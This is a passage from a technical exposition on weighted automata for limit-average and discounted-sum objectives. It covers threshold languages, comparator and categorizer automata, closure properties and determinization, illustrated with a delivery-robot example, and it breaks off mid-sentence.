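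With a pass mark of 1, the one-state robot automaton accepts a history that idles only at steps that are powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), because the idle steps become so rare that the average tends to 1.

Suppose some Büchi automaton accepted exactly the passing histories. Its accepting run on this history visits some accepting state infinitely often, so two of those visits have an idle step between them. Repeating the stretch between these two visits forever gives another accepted history. But the new history idles at least once in every repetition, and all repetitions have the same length, so its average is below 1 and it should fail.

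The argument also works for a pass mark of 1/2, starting from a history that alternates deliveries and idle steps, with an extra idle step at longer and longer intervals. Its average is 1/2, but some stretch between two visits to the same accepting state contains more idle steps than deliveries. In both cases, passing depends on whether lapses keep getting rarer, and a finite automaton cannot distinguish this from lapses at a very low but constant rate.

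### Gap values for discounted sums

For discounted sums, it helps to track what the rest of the history still has to contribute. Let t be the target and u the sequence of weights so far. The gap value g(u) is the discounted sum that the remaining weights must have for the whole history to score exactly t. It follows a simple recurrence:

g(empty) = t
g(u·a) = d(g(u) − a)

Here u·a is u followed by the weight a. After a, the remaining weights must contribute g(u) − a, measured from the current step. Measured from the next step, this amount is d times as large, because the remaining weights are discounted by one more factor of λ. In closed form, g(u) = dⁿ(t − S(u)), where n is the length of u and S(u) is its discounted sum.

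Suppose the robot's base is d = 2, so λ = 1/2, and its target is 2/3. Each weight is 0 or 1, so the remaining weights can contribute anything from 0 to 2. The history is certain to pass if the gap is 0 or less, and certain to fail if the gap is above 2.

The gap starts at 2/3. If the first weight is 1, the gap becomes 2(2/3 − 1) = −2/3 and the history passes. If the first weight is 0, the gap becomes 4/3. From there, another 0 gives 8/3, which is out of reach, while a 1 brings the gap back to 2/3. This gives an automaton with four states:

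| State | After weight 0 | After weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap 2/3 | Gap 4/3 | Pass |
| Gap 4/3 | Fail | Gap 2/3 |
| Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fail | Fail | Fail |

All states except "Fail" are accepting. The only history that never reaches "Pass" or "Fail" is 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which scores exactly 2/3 and therefore passes. If a history had to score more than 2/3 to pass, only "Pass" would be accepting.

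This construction works for every whole-number base and every rational target. If the target has denominator q and all weights are whole numbers, every later gap is a multiple of 1/q, because the recurrence only subtracts whole numbers and multiplies by d. The gaps that leave the comparison undecided lie in a bounded range, so there are finitely many of them.

With d = 3/2 and the same target, the denominators grow instead. The remaining weights can now contribute up to 3. On the history 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the gaps are

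2/3, 1, 3/2, 3/4, 9/8, 3/16, 9/32, …

From 3/2 onwards, every gap is an odd number divided by a power of two. Each step multiplies it by 3/2, which doubles the denominator, so no gap ever repeats. The comparison can also stay open forever, because a 0 keeps it open if the gap is at most 2 and a 1 keeps it open if the gap is above 1, and every gap meets at least one of these conditions.

A history that follows such choices forever scores exactly 2/3, and after n steps the discounted sum of its remaining weights equals gₙ, the gap at that point. Suppose a Büchi automaton could recognise the passing histories. It has finitely many states, so there must be two late points m and n in this history where it can be in the same set of states. The automaton then accepts the same continuations from both points. The weights after point n complete a passing history from point n, so they must also complete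 one from point m, which means that gₙ is at least gₘ. By the same reasoning, gₘ is at least gₙ, so the two gaps are equal. But their denominators differ, so no such automaton exists.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved non-regularity in this way for bases between 1 and 2, which include the robot's base of 10/9. Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi (2018), in *Comparator automata in quantitative verification*, extended the result to every rational base that is not a whole number. For bases above 2, the weights 0 and 1 leave some gaps where either choice settles the comparison, so the proof uses more weights. For d = 5/2, it uses the weights 0, 1 and 2 with a threshold of 2, and some choice again always keeps the comparison open.

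### Pass marks that no history comes near

Both proofs rely on histories that score exactly the pass mark. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore also consider isolated cut-points, which are thresholds η with some margin ε > 0 such that

|L(w) − η| > ε for every history w.

For a discounted sum, isolation always makes the cut-point language ω-regular, even for nondeterministic automata and for any discount factor λ. Suppose every history's value differs from the threshold by more than ε. After n steps, the final value is within Vλⁿ/(1 − λ) of what the best run has collected so far, where V is the largest absolute weight. Once this bound is below ε, the possible final values span less than 2ε, so they cannot lie on both sides of the threshold. The first n steps therefore determine whether the history is accepted, and a finite automaton can record them.

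With d = 3 and weights 0 and 1, for example, a history that starts with 0 scores at most 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1/2, and one that starts with 1 scores at least 1. A pass mark of 3/4 is therefore isolated, and a history passes exactly when its first weight is 1. For the robot with λ = 0.9, no pass mark from 0 to 10 is isolated, because the weights 0 and 1 can produce every discounted sum between 0 and 1/(1 − λ) whenever λ is at least 1/2. Some history scores exactly 7, for instance, and another scores exactly 7.01.

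For a deterministic limit-average automaton, the proof uses the strongly connected components, groups of states that can all reach one another. Every run eventually stays within one component. If the lowest and highest cycle averages in that component are m and M, runs that stay there can have any long-run average from m to M. An isolated threshold therefore lies outside all these intervals, and a history passes exactly when its run settles in a component whose interval lies above the threshold.

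Suppose a robot can work in a basic mode, with averages from 0 to 0.5, or switch permanently to a premium mode, with averages from 0.8 to 1. A pass mark of 0.6 simply requires the robot to switch to premium eventually. A pass mark of 0.9 is not isolated, because whether the robot passes also depends on how well it performs in premium mode.

Isolation also protects the specification against small errors in the weights. If every weight changes by at most ε, a limit average changes by at most ε and a discounted sum by at most ε/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.9, errors of 0.001 shift a discounted sum by at most 0.01, so they cannot change any verdict if every score is more than 0.01 from the mark. Without isolation, arbitrarily small errors can change a verdict. If a delivery has weight 1.01 instead of 1, a robot that idles once every 200 steps averages about 1.005 and passes a mark of 1 that it should miss.

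Chatterjee and colleagues left open whether isolated cut-points of nondeterministic limit-average automata always give ω-regular languages. The proof for deterministic automata does not carry over, because the value of a history depends on its best run. A threshold inside a component's interval may still be isolated if every history with a run at that level also has a better run elsewhere.

*Mean-Payoff Automaton Expressions* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) builds objectives from deterministic limit-average automata by taking maxima, minima and sums, and shows that isolated thresholds give ω-regular languages for all of these objectives. The class includes some nondeterministic objectives, such as the two-ward objective, which is the maximum of two deterministic averages. But nondeterministic limit-average automata can also define objectives outside this class, so the result does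 not settle the question for all of them.

### Comparator automata

Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi call an automaton that checks such comparisons a comparator. It reads two weight sequences in parallel and accepts if the chosen relation, such as "at least" or "equal to", holds between their values. For discounted sums with a whole-number base d, the comparator works much like column addition. It guesses the base-d digits of the difference between the two sums one at a time and checks them with a bounded carry.

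One can check a pass mark by fixing one of the sequences. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi, 2021) builds the threshold directly into the comparator and shows that comparators for all rational thresholds exist exactly when d is an integer. The automaton has on the order of μn/(d − 1) states, where μ is the largest absolute weight and n is the length of the threshold's repeating expansion in base d. In base 2, for instance, 2/3 is 0.101010…, which repeats every two digits, so n is small.

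For every base, a history that misses the mark misses it by some positive amount, so its failure becomes certain after finitely many steps. With d = 3/2, however, no fixed amount of memory is enough to recognise all the finite parts after which failure is certain.

The paper applies comparators to games in which two players take turns moving along the edges of a graph. One player tries to keep the discounted cost below a given bound, and the other tries to push it above. The usual method, value iteration, computes the best achievable cost for games of one step, two steps, and so on, until the result is precise enough to identify the exact optimum. The number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of positions, and the numbers get longer in every round. With a comparator, it is enough to decide whether one player can avoid the state "Fail", which takes time linear in the size of the game.

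The experiments used about 290 games with d = 2 and random weights. Within the time limit, value iteration for the optimum solved only games with fewer than 200 positions, whereas the comparator method solved some with more than 50,000. A version of value iteration that stops as soon as the bound is clearly met or missed was fast for bounds far from the optimum and slow for bounds close to it, while the comparator method took about the same time for all bounds. The comparator method scales poorly to large weights because its running time grows with μ itself, not with the number of digits in μ. These tests used weights only up to 5.

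Comparators also make it easy to combine a cost bound with an ω-regular goal, such as visiting a charging station infinitely often, because both conditions are automata that can run side by side. Finding a cost-optimal strategy that also satisfies such a goal is not possible in general.

However, the restriction to integer bases means that λ can only be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. At λ = 1/2, with weights between 0 and 1, everything from step 10 onwards contributes less than 0.002 to the score. The exact methods therefore apply only to objectives where the first few steps determine nearly all of the score.

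### Sorting scores into several bins

A pass mark distinguishes only two outcomes, but a user may want to distinguish losses, moderate gains and large gains. *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026) introduces the categorizer automaton for this purpose. The thresholds divide the number line into n intervals, or bins. A categorizer is a deterministic automaton with a separate set Fᵢ of accepting states for each bin i, and a run visits Fᵢ infinitely often exactly when the discounted sum lies in bin i. Like comparators, categorizers exist for all rational thresholds exactly when d is an integer.

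The obvious construction runs one comparator per threshold in parallel. Each of its states combines one state from each comparator, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of thresholds. Most of these combinations can never occur, because one gap and the number of steps determine the gaps to all the other thresholds. After n steps with discounted sum S, the gaps to thresholds t₁ and t₂ are dⁿ(t₁ − S) and dⁿ(t₂ − S), so their difference is dⁿ(t₁ − t₂), which does not depend on the weights.

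Suppose the robot with d = 2 and weights 0 and 1 has thresholds at 2/3 and 1:

| Weights so far | Gap to 2/3 | Gap to 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 4/3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1 | 2/3 | 2 | 4/3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 4/3 | 4 | 8/3 |

The remaining weights can contribute at most 2, so a gap of 4 means that the history will stay below 1. After three steps, the two comparisons cannot both be open, whatever the weights were, because their gaps are then 8/3 apart and open gaps must lie between 0 and 2.

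The general construction uses both facts. While several thresholds are open, the state stores the lowest open threshold, its gap and the number of steps so far. Once only one is open, the state no longer needs the step count, and once none is open, it stores only the bin. The differences grow so fast that the phase with several open thresholds lasts only a logarithmic number of steps. The total number of states is at most on the order of

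nμq(1 + log_d(μq))

where q is the largest denominator among the thresholds. For fixed μ and q, this is linear in the number of bins.

With enough bins, a categorizer also approximates the score. Suppose d = 2, the weights are −1, 0 and 1, and the thresholds run from −2 to 2 at intervals of 0.01. After 16 steps, at most one of these 401 thresholds is still undecided, and the construction needs at most about 2.7 million states. Using 401 separate comparators would give about 10¹⁹¹ combinations of states, even if each comparator had only three states.

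### Policies for utilities that jump at a threshold

Bertrand and colleagues use categorizers to find policies in MDPs when the value of an outcome is not proportional to its score. A utility function u assigns a value to each score, and the aim is to maximise the expected value of u. In the simplest case, u is 1 for scores that reach a pass mark and 0 for scores that miss it, so its expected value is the probability of passing.

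The best policy for such a utility can differ from the one with the best expected score. Suppose one policy always scores 2/3, and another scores 1 or 0 with equal probability. The first has the higher expected score but never reaches a pass mark of 3/4, which the second reaches half the time. The best action can also depend on the rewards so far, since an agent that has almost reached the mark may need to act differently from one that is far behind. The usual equations for expected discounted reward therefore no longer work, because they assign only one value to each state of the environment.

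The algorithm replaces each state of the MDP with a pair of an MDP state and a categorizer state. Landing in a given bin then means visiting certain pairs infinitely often. If the utility is constant within each bin, its expected value is a weighted sum of the probabilities of these events, which an existing MDP algorithm can maximise. This gives the exact optimum and a finite-memory policy that achieves it. Earlier algorithms either stopped after a fixed number of steps or left scores close to the threshold undecided.

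Bertrand and colleagues also allow the utility to vary within each bin if it is Lipschitz there, meaning that a change of x in the score changes the utility by at most Lx for some constant L. It can still jump between bins. The algorithm divides the bins into smaller ones, treats the utility as constant in each and solves the simplified problem. If the smaller bins are narrow enough that the simplified utility is everywhere within ε/2 of the true one, the resulting policy is within ε of the optimum.

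Both algorithms run in pseudo-polynomial time. Their running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP, the number of bins, and the values of the largest reward and the largest denominator, but these values can be exponential in the number of digits needed to write them. The second algorithm's running time is also polynomial in L and 1/ε.

This dependence on numerical values is probably unavoidable, because the problem is PSPACE-hard even for d = 2, three bins and whole-number thresholds. The proof uses a puzzle in which an agent and a fair coin take turns deciding whether to include the next number from a list. Deciding whether the agent can guarantee a total of exactly T is PSPACE-complete. To turn the puzzle into a discounted MDP, the proof multiplies the i-th number by 2ⁱ⁻¹, which cancels the discounting. The utility is 1 if the score is T and 0 if it is lower or higher, so the agent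 can guarantee the total exactly when the best expected utility is 1. The multiplied rewards have few digits, but their values can be enormous, so the hardness result does not conflict with the pseudo-polynomial algorithm.

### What is possible for other discount factors

For a non-integer base, some rational thresholds may still have comparators, but nobody has characterised which ones do. An automaton could instead sort only the scores that are at least ε from every threshold. Bertrand and colleagues point out that this would work well for continuous utilities, but not for utilities that jump at a threshold, where a tiny difference in the score can matter a great deal.

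In a follow-up paper, *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026), Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues prove that the set of histories that score exactly t is ω-regular if and only if each of these histories has finitely many different gap values. No known algorithm can check this condition in all cases, because such an algorithm would also decide whether any history scores exactly t. That is the open question that *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2025) connects to discounted-sum automata.

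The difficulty largely disappears when chance alone generates the history. This happens in a finite Markov chain, and an MDP becomes one once the agent follows a fixed finite-memory policy. In such a chain, histories whose score is exactly t but which have infinitely many different gaps have probability zero. The remaining histories with score t form an ω-regular set, so an algorithm can compute the probability of scoring exactly t for any rational discount factor, again in pseudo-polynomial time.

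This also makes it possible to estimate the probability of passing to any desired precision. After n steps, some histories are certain to pass, some are certain to fail and the rest are undecided. As n grows, the probability of the undecided histories tends to the probability of scoring exactly t. This limit may be positive, so increasing n does not always close the gap between the upper and lower bounds. Once the probability of scoring exactly t is known, the algorithm can account for it separately and stop when the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

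If the agent chooses its actions, the result covers only policies with finite memory, for which the best probability of an exact hit is computable. The paper gives an example in which a policy with infinite memory hits the target with probability 1, while every policy with finite memory hits it with probability 0.

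## Which graded objectives can be combined without leaving the model?

A designer often wants to combine several scores for the same history into one objective. The usual operations are the maximum, the minimum, the sum and the complement, which is 1 minus the score. Neither limit-average nor discounted-sum automata can always express the minimum of two scores, and limit-average automata cannot always express the sum.

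Suppose one automaton scores the robot's service to ward a and another scores its service to ward b. The minimum is the score of the worse-served ward, so the robot cannot make up for neglecting one ward by serving the other. The maximum is the score of the better-served ward, and the sum measures total service. The complement turns a score to maximize into one to minimize, such as a delivery rate into the share of steps without a delivery. For scores of 0 and 1, the minimum, maximum and complement are the logical operations "and", "or" and "not".

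Sums also arise when an objective has separate parts. In the two-bank example, Chatterjee and colleagues let the investor put 50 dollars in each bank. The sum of the two automata, with their weights halved, has four states, one for each combination of good and bad times. The investor receives 7 dollars per step when both banks are in good times and 3 when both are in bad times.

### Which operations work

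A class of automata is closed under an operation if the result of applying it to automata in the class is always the quantitative language of another automaton in the class. Chatterjee and colleagues establish the following closure properties:

| Class of automata | Maximum | Minimum | Complement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic limit average | no | no | no | no |
| Nondeterministic limit average | yes | no | no | no |
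| Deterministic discounted sum | no | no | yes | yes |
| Nondeterministic discounted sum | yes | no | no | yes |

For discounted sums, "no" means that the operation fails for some discount factors. The two automata must also share the same discount factor.

A nondeterministic automaton expresses the maximum of two objectives by branching at its first transition, as in the two-ward example. A product automaton expresses the sum of two discounted-sum objectives by running their automata side by side and adding the weights at each step. If the original automata have n₁ and n₂ states, the product has n₁ × n₂.

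Replacing every weight v with 1 − λ − v complements a deterministic discounted-sum automaton. A weight of 1 − λ at every step has a discounted sum of 1, so each history's new value is 1 minus its old one. At λ = 0.9, a delivery then has weight −0.9 and an idle step has weight 0.1, so the score of H1 changes from 5.26 to −4.26. This does not work for nondeterministic automata, which take the value of the best run, because the replacement makes the worst run the best. If a history has two runs with values 6 and 4, the complement of its value is −5, but the new automaton returns −3.

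### Why limit averages do not add

Running two limit-average automata side by side and adding their weights at each step can give the wrong sum, because their averages may reach their lowest levels at different times. For the robot whose blocks of deliveries and idle steps double in length, the share of deliveries and the share of idle steps each have a limit inferior of 1/3, so the correct sum is 2/3. But every step is either a delivery or idle, so the combined automaton emits 1 at every step and returns 1.

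The error can be even larger. If each block is as long as the square of the total length of all earlier blocks, both shares keep returning to values ever closer to 0. The scores then sum to 0, while the side-by-side automaton still returns 1. For deterministic automata, the error disappears on histories that settle into a repeating cycle, because both averages converge.

No other construction works for every history, even with nondeterminism. Suppose an automaton could compute the sum of the two shares. A history that repeats N deliveries and N idle steps must score 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. A history that ends with deliveries forever also scores 1, as does one that ends with idle steps forever, so no cycle on only deliveries or only idle steps can average more than 1. If N is large enough, the best run must therefore use a delivery cycle and an idle cycle that both average 1, and it can move back and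 forth between them. If the robot instead alternates between longer and longer stretches of deliveries and idle steps, so that both shares have a limit inferior of 0, the automaton still has a run with average 1, although the correct sum is 0.

The complement fails for a similar reason. The doubling-block robot has a delivery score of 1/3, so its complement should be 2/3. Swapping the weights 0 and 1 gives the share of idle steps, but the limit inferior of that share is also 1/3. The correct value is its limit superior, which a deterministic automaton that uses the limit inferior cannot compute.

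### Why the minimum fails

For averages, suppose an automaton could compute the smaller of the two wards' delivery rates. If it had a cycle that reads only a's and has positive total weight, the robot could reach that cycle and then serve only ward a. The automaton would return a positive score, but the smaller rate would be 0. Every cycle on a's alone must therefore have total weight at most 0, and so must every cycle on b's alone.

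If the robot alternates between N deliveries to ward a and N to ward b, its smaller rate is 1/2. In each block, only a limited number of steps lie outside the cycles, so the automaton's average is at most an amount that shrinks to 0 as N grows. For large N, the average is below 1/2, a contradiction.

The proof for discounted sums uses the arithmetic of λ. Let λ = 0.9, and suppose the robot delivers to one of the two wards at every step. The two scores add up to 10, so the smaller one is at most 5. Some history gives both wards exactly 5, because weights of 0 and 1 can produce every discounted sum from 0 to 10.

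If an automaton computed the smaller score, its highest value would be 5. In a finite graph, some run with the highest discounted sum makes the same choice whenever it returns to a state. A history that settles into a repeating cycle would therefore also score 5 and divide the service equally, so the difference between its two scores would be

±1 ± 0.9 ± 0.9² ± 0.9³ ± … = 0

with signs that eventually repeat. If they repeat every n steps, multiplying by 1 − 0.9ⁿ leaves a finite sum of powers of 0.9 with whole-number coefficients, starting with 1 or −1. Multiplying by a large enough power of 10 then turns every term into a whole number. All terms except the first are divisible by 9, while the first is plus or minus a power of 10. They cannot add up to 0, so no such automaton exists.

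Chatterjee and colleagues use this approach for discount factors between 1/2 and 1 that solve no polynomial equation with rational coefficients. The divisibility step adapts it to λ = 0.9. The example also shows why nondeterministic discounted-sum automata lack complements. A nondeterministic automaton can compute the larger score, and the smaller score is 10 minus the larger one. If that automaton had a complement, adding a constant to the complement would give the smaller score.

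### How closure helps with checking

Closure matters for the inclusion question. Inclusion fails exactly when A scores higher than B on some history w, that is, when

L_A(w) + (1 − L_B(w)) > 1.

If the class is closed under complement and sum, a single automaton can compute the left side. Inclusion then reduces to nonemptiness with a strict threshold, which an algorithm can decide by computing that automaton's highest value.

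An automaton A is included in B if A's value is at most B's on every word. One way to check this is to add A to the complement of B and bound the value of the sum. For discounted-sum automata, this works whenever B is deterministic, even if A is not, because only B is complemented. Nondeterministic discounted-sum automata are not closed under complement, so the method fails if B is nondeterministic, and whether inclusion is decidable then remains open in general. Nondeterministic limit-average automata are closed under neither sum nor complement, and inclusion is undecidable for them.

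Inclusion can be decidable even when a class lacks closure. Deterministic limit-average automata are not closed under complement or sum, but an algorithm can test whether one automaton A is included in another, B, by running them side by side and looking for a cycle on which A has the larger total weight. Repeating such a cycle forever gives a history on which A scores higher. Conversely, if A scores higher on some history, then A's running average must exceed B's by a fixed amount whenever B's is close to its limit inferior, so such a cycle must exist. In the motor example with the lower allowance for switching off, "on, off" is such a cycle.

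### Discounting with a whole-number base

*Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata* (Boker and Henzinger, 2014) shows that discounted-sum automata are closed under minimum, maximum, addition and subtraction when the base d is a whole number. Nondeterministic automata with such a base have deterministic equivalents, so they can be complemented and added. This leaves only the maximum or minimum to compute.

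The construction runs the two automata side by side and stores the lead of one over the other, rescaled to undo the discounting so far. Once the remaining weights can no longer reverse the lead, the construction follows only the automaton that is ahead. If the discount base is a whole number, only finitely many leads can still be reversed, for the same reason that only finitely many gaps to a pass mark leave the result undecided.

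For the two wards with d = 2, the first delivery settles the comparison. If it goes to ward a, the rescaled lead becomes 2. From then on, ward b can gain at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so it can draw level but not overtake. An automaton for the minimum therefore needs only three states. Each entry gives the next state and the weight:

| State | a | b | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Count b, 0 | Count a, 0 | Start, 0 |
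| Count a | Count a, 1 | Count a, 0 | Count a, 0 |
| Count b | Count b, 0 | Count b, 1 | Count b, 0 |

With other bases, even capping a score at a fixed level can be impossible. Boker and Henzinger give a deterministic automaton with base 5/2 and show that no other automaton, even a nondeterministic one, can compute the minimum of the first automaton's score and 0. The rescaled distance between the running total and the cap can be arbitrarily small, and each step of weight 0 multiplies it by 5/2. An automaton with n states must repeat a state within n such steps, so it cannot distinguish all these distances.

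### Mean-payoff automaton expressions

For averages, *Mean-Payoff Automaton Expressions* by Chatterjee and colleagues keeps the automata separate and combines only their final scores. The following grammar defines an expression E:

E ::= A | max(E, E) | min(E, E) | sum(E, E)

Here A is any deterministic limit-average automaton, with either the limit inferior or the limit superior. On the doubling-block history, the delivery and idle scores now correctly add up to 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

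Expressions also have complements. To negate an expression, one swaps maxima and minima and negates each automaton. Negating an automaton means reversing the sign of every weight and swapping the limit inferior and limit superior, which is why the grammar allows both limits. Adding the constant 1 to the negated expression gives the complement, which is 1 minus the original score.

All four decision problems are decidable for expressions. The algorithm computes the set of all values an expression can take:

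1. It runs the n automata in the expression side by side. Every simple cycle of the combined automaton, meaning a cycle that repeats no state, gives a vector of n average weights.
2. For each strongly connected component, it forms the convex hull of these vectors, which contains all their weighted averages. Histories that settle into a repeating cycle can reach or come arbitrarily close to every point in the hull.
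3. It adds the vectors that only other histories can reach. If all automata use the limit inferior, it does this by taking the smallest value in each coordinate over finite sets of points in the hull. Automata with the limit superior need a change of sign before and after this step.
4. It applies the maxima, minima and sums in the expression to the vectors. The result is a finite union of intervals of numbers.

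When every step is a delivery to ward a or b, the two simple cycles have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose convex hull is the line segment between them. If the deliveries alternate between the wards in blocks that double in length, the running averages move between (1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3). Taking the smaller value in each coordinate gives (1/3, 1/3), which lies below the segment. Varying the block lengths gives every point in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

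The smaller of the two delivery rates can therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2, and their sum can be anything from 0 to 1. The sum is exactly 1 for every history that settles into a repeating cycle, so an algorithm that checked only these histories would incorrectly return 1 as the sum for all histories.

With three or more automata, taking minima of the cycle vectors and then forming the convex hull can miss points in the full set. Suppose the cycle vectors are (0, 1, 0), (−1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The midpoint of the last two is (0, 0, 1), and its coordinatewise minimum with the first is (0, 0, 0). Taking minima of the original vectors adds only (−1, −1, 0), and no weighted average of these four vectors equals (0, 0, 0). The algorithm therefore describes the full set with up to n·mⁿ linear inequalities for m cycle vectors.

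Once the algorithm has the set of possible values, it can answer the four questions directly. For inclusion, it checks whether F − E is ever negative. The largest absolute value of F − E is the distance between the two specifications, which measures how far an implementation may exceed its budget. A pass mark is isolated exactly when it lies outside all the intervals in the set.

### The cost of checking expressions

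The original algorithm can take quadruply exponential time. Velner (2011), in *The Complexity of Mean-Payoff Automaton Expression*, improves on this bound by showing that all four problems are PSPACE-complete and that an algorithm can compute the distance with polynomial memory.

Velner replaces the geometric construction with a search for suitable combinations of cycles. Several limit inferiors can stay above their thresholds only if a single mixture of cycles meets every threshold. In the two-ward example, using both cycles equally gives each ward a rate of 1/2, but no mixture gives both wards 0.6. Limit superiors are easier to satisfy because a history can approach their thresholds at different times. If the history alternates between the two cycles in ever longer blocks, both wards can have a limit superior of 1.

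If an expression contains both limit-superior and limit-inferior averages, the algorithm looks for one mixture per limit-superior threshold, and each mixture must also meet all the limit-inferior thresholds. For sums, it treats the thresholds of the parts as unknowns that must add up to the required total. For a maximum, it splits the expression into two and takes the larger result.

The resulting linear program can have a huge number of variables, one for every simple cycle. However, it has few constraints besides non-negativity, so some optimal solution uses only polynomially many cycles. The algorithm guesses these cycles and checks them by running the automata in parallel, without storing the full combined automaton.

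The problems are PSPACE-hard because an expression can encode whether several finite automata accept a common finite word. For each finite automaton, a limit-average automaton returns 1 if the finite automaton accepts the word before an end marker and −1 otherwise. The minimum of these scores is 1 exactly when all the finite automata accept the word.

Expressions can define the minimum of two delivery rates, which nondeterministic limit-average automata cannot, but they cannot define everything that those automata can. For example, the three-state nondeterministic automaton for "idle only finitely often" leaves a margin between the values of histories that satisfy the requirement and those that violate it, and no expression can do this. Once the combined automaton enters a component it cannot leave, the robot can still deliver forever or idle forever. The possible values in that component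 form an interval, so no margin can separate the two kinds of history.

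## When can a nondeterministic scoring automaton be made deterministic?

Every nondeterministic discounted-sum automaton has a deterministic equivalent if the base d = 1/λ is a whole number. For every other rational base, some of these automata have none, although deterministic automata can approximate their scores as closely as desired. Some nondeterministic limit-average automata do not even have a close deterministic approximation.

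Deterministic automata can serve directly as reward machines, and all four comparison questions can be solved for them in polynomial time. Nondeterministic automata express more and are often much smaller. Suppose the robot's first inspection should earn a reward of 1 if the robot made a delivery exactly k steps earlier. A nondeterministic automaton needs about k states, because at each delivery it can branch into a run that counts k steps. A deterministic automaton needs at least 2ᵏ states, because its states must record which of the last k steps were deliveries. For k = 20, that is about 20 states versus more than a million. Boker and Henzinger use a similar example to show that converting an automaton to a deterministic equivalent, called determinization, can require exponentially many states.

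### Run differences

For accept-or-reject automata on finite words, the standard conversion is the subset construction. Each state of the new automaton is the set of states that the old one could be in. For scores, the set is not enough, because the runs that lead to these states may have collected different amounts. Boker and Henzinger therefore store a run difference for each state q in the set. If u is the history so far and n is its length, the run difference is

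D(q, u) = dⁿ(best(u) − best(q, u))

where best(u) is the highest discounted sum of any run on u, and best(q, u) is the highest among the runs that end in q. The factor dⁿ undoes the discounting so far, as it does for gap values. A run that continues from q must gain more than D(q, u) on the leading run, measured from the current step, to overtake it.

When the next label σ arrives, the construction takes four steps:

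1. For each state q′, compute c(q′), the largest value of γ(q, σ, q′) − D(q, u) over all states q with a transition to q′ on σ.
2. Emit the largest of these numbers, c, as the weight of the new transition.
3. Set the new run difference of q′ to d(c − c(q′)).
4. Drop q′ if its difference is at least 2T, where T is the difference between the automaton's largest and smallest weights.

Dropping a state is safe because the trailing run can at best draw level. It can gain at most T per step, so over the rest of the history it gains at most T(1 + 1/d + 1/d² + …) = Td/(d − 1), which is no more than 2T when d is at least 2.

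Suppose the robot delivers small parcels worth 1 and large parcels worth 2, and its score is the discounted total for the better-served ward. The labels a₁ and a₂ stand for a small and a large parcel to ward a, and b₁ and b₂ for parcels to ward b. As before, the nondeterministic automaton chooses at the first step which ward to count. With d = 2, T is 2 and the construction drops a ward once it trails by 4 or more. Each entry gives the next state and the weight:

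| State | i | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Level, 0 | a leads by 2, 1 | Only a, 2 | b leads by 2, 1 | Only b, 2 |
| a leads by 2 | Only a, 0 | Only a, 1 | Only a, 2 | a leads by 2, 0 | Level, 0 |
| b leads by 2 | Only b, 0 | b leads by 2, 0 | Level, 0 | Only b, 1 | Only b, 2 |
| Only a | Only a, 0 | Only a, 1 | Only a, 2 | Only a, 0 | Only a, 0 |
| Only b | Only b, 0 | Only b, 0 | Only b, 0 | Only b, 1 | Only b, 2 |

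The automaton starts in "Level". After a₁, c(q′) is 1 for ward a and 0 for ward b, so the automaton emits 1 and ward b trails by 2(1 − 0) = 2. If b₂ follows, both values are 0 and the wards are level again. This is correct because a large parcel at step 1 is worth 2 × 1/2 = 1, the same as a small parcel at step 0.

As with gap values, the table is finite because d and the weights are whole numbers, which makes every run difference that the construction keeps a whole number below 2T. For rational weights, let m be T multiplied by the weights' least common denominator. Each of the n original states then has at most m possible differences. Boker and Henzinger bound the number of states by mⁿ, although counting "dropped" as a further value makes it (m + 1)ⁿ. They also construct three-state automata with one weight of size k for which every deterministic equivalent has at least k − d states, so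 one more digit in a weight can make the result ten times as large.

### Why other bases can fail

The same procedure works for any base d, provided it terminates. When d is below 2, the limit for dropping a state is Td/(d − 1). If d is not a whole number, the procedure may keep producing new differences forever. Boker and Henzinger show this with an automaton that has two runs on every history. For d = 5/2, its labels are −2, 0, 2, 4 and 5. The first run has weight 0 at every step, and the second run's weight at each step is the label.

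On the history −2, 4, 2, 0, 2, 2, 2, …, the second run trails the first by

5, 5/2, 5/4, 25/8, 45/16, 65/32, 5/64, …

As with the gap values for d = 3/2, the denominator doubles at every step, so no difference repeats. If the labels are chosen suitably, the difference never exceeds 5, so the second run can always overtake if the label 5 follows often enough.

Each difference also needs its own state. Let g be the difference after n steps. If only zeros follow, the history scores 0, the value of the first run. If only fives follow, the second run is better, and the history scores (25/3 − g)/dⁿ. In a deterministic automaton with this base, subtracting one continuation's score from the other's and multiplying by dⁿ gives a number that depends only on the state after n steps. Prefixes with different values of g must therefore lead to different states, and g takes infinitely many values. The argument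 works for every base h/k in lowest terms with k above 1, because the denominators grow by a factor of k at each step.

Some automata with such bases still have deterministic equivalents. Almagor and Dafni (2023) write in *Determinization of Integral Discounted-Sum Automata is Decidable* that recognising which ones do is an open problem because of difficulties in number theory.

### Approximate determinization of discounted sums

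Discounting shrinks the effect of late weights, so a deterministic automaton can always approximate a discounted score. In the simplest method, the automaton stores the first l labels and afterwards emits the midpoint between the smallest and largest weights. For the two-ward robot with λ = 0.9 and weights 0 and 1, the error is at most 5 × 0.9ˡ. Keeping this bound to 0.01 or less requires l = 59, and with three labels (a, b and i) there are more than 10²⁸ histories of that length.

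Boker and Henzinger avoid this growth by rounding the run differences to a fixed grid. Rounding at every step might seem to let errors build up without limit, but the errors are subject to discounting as well. If each rounding changes a difference by at most r, the total error is at most

r(λ + λ² + λ³ + …) = rλ/(1 − λ)

which is 9r at λ = 0.9. A grid with steps of 1/450 gives r = 1/900 and a total error of at most 0.01. The two-ward automaton only has to store which ward leads and by how much, up to a limit of 10, so about 9,000 states are enough.

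In general, for an error of at most ε, the construction needs up to about

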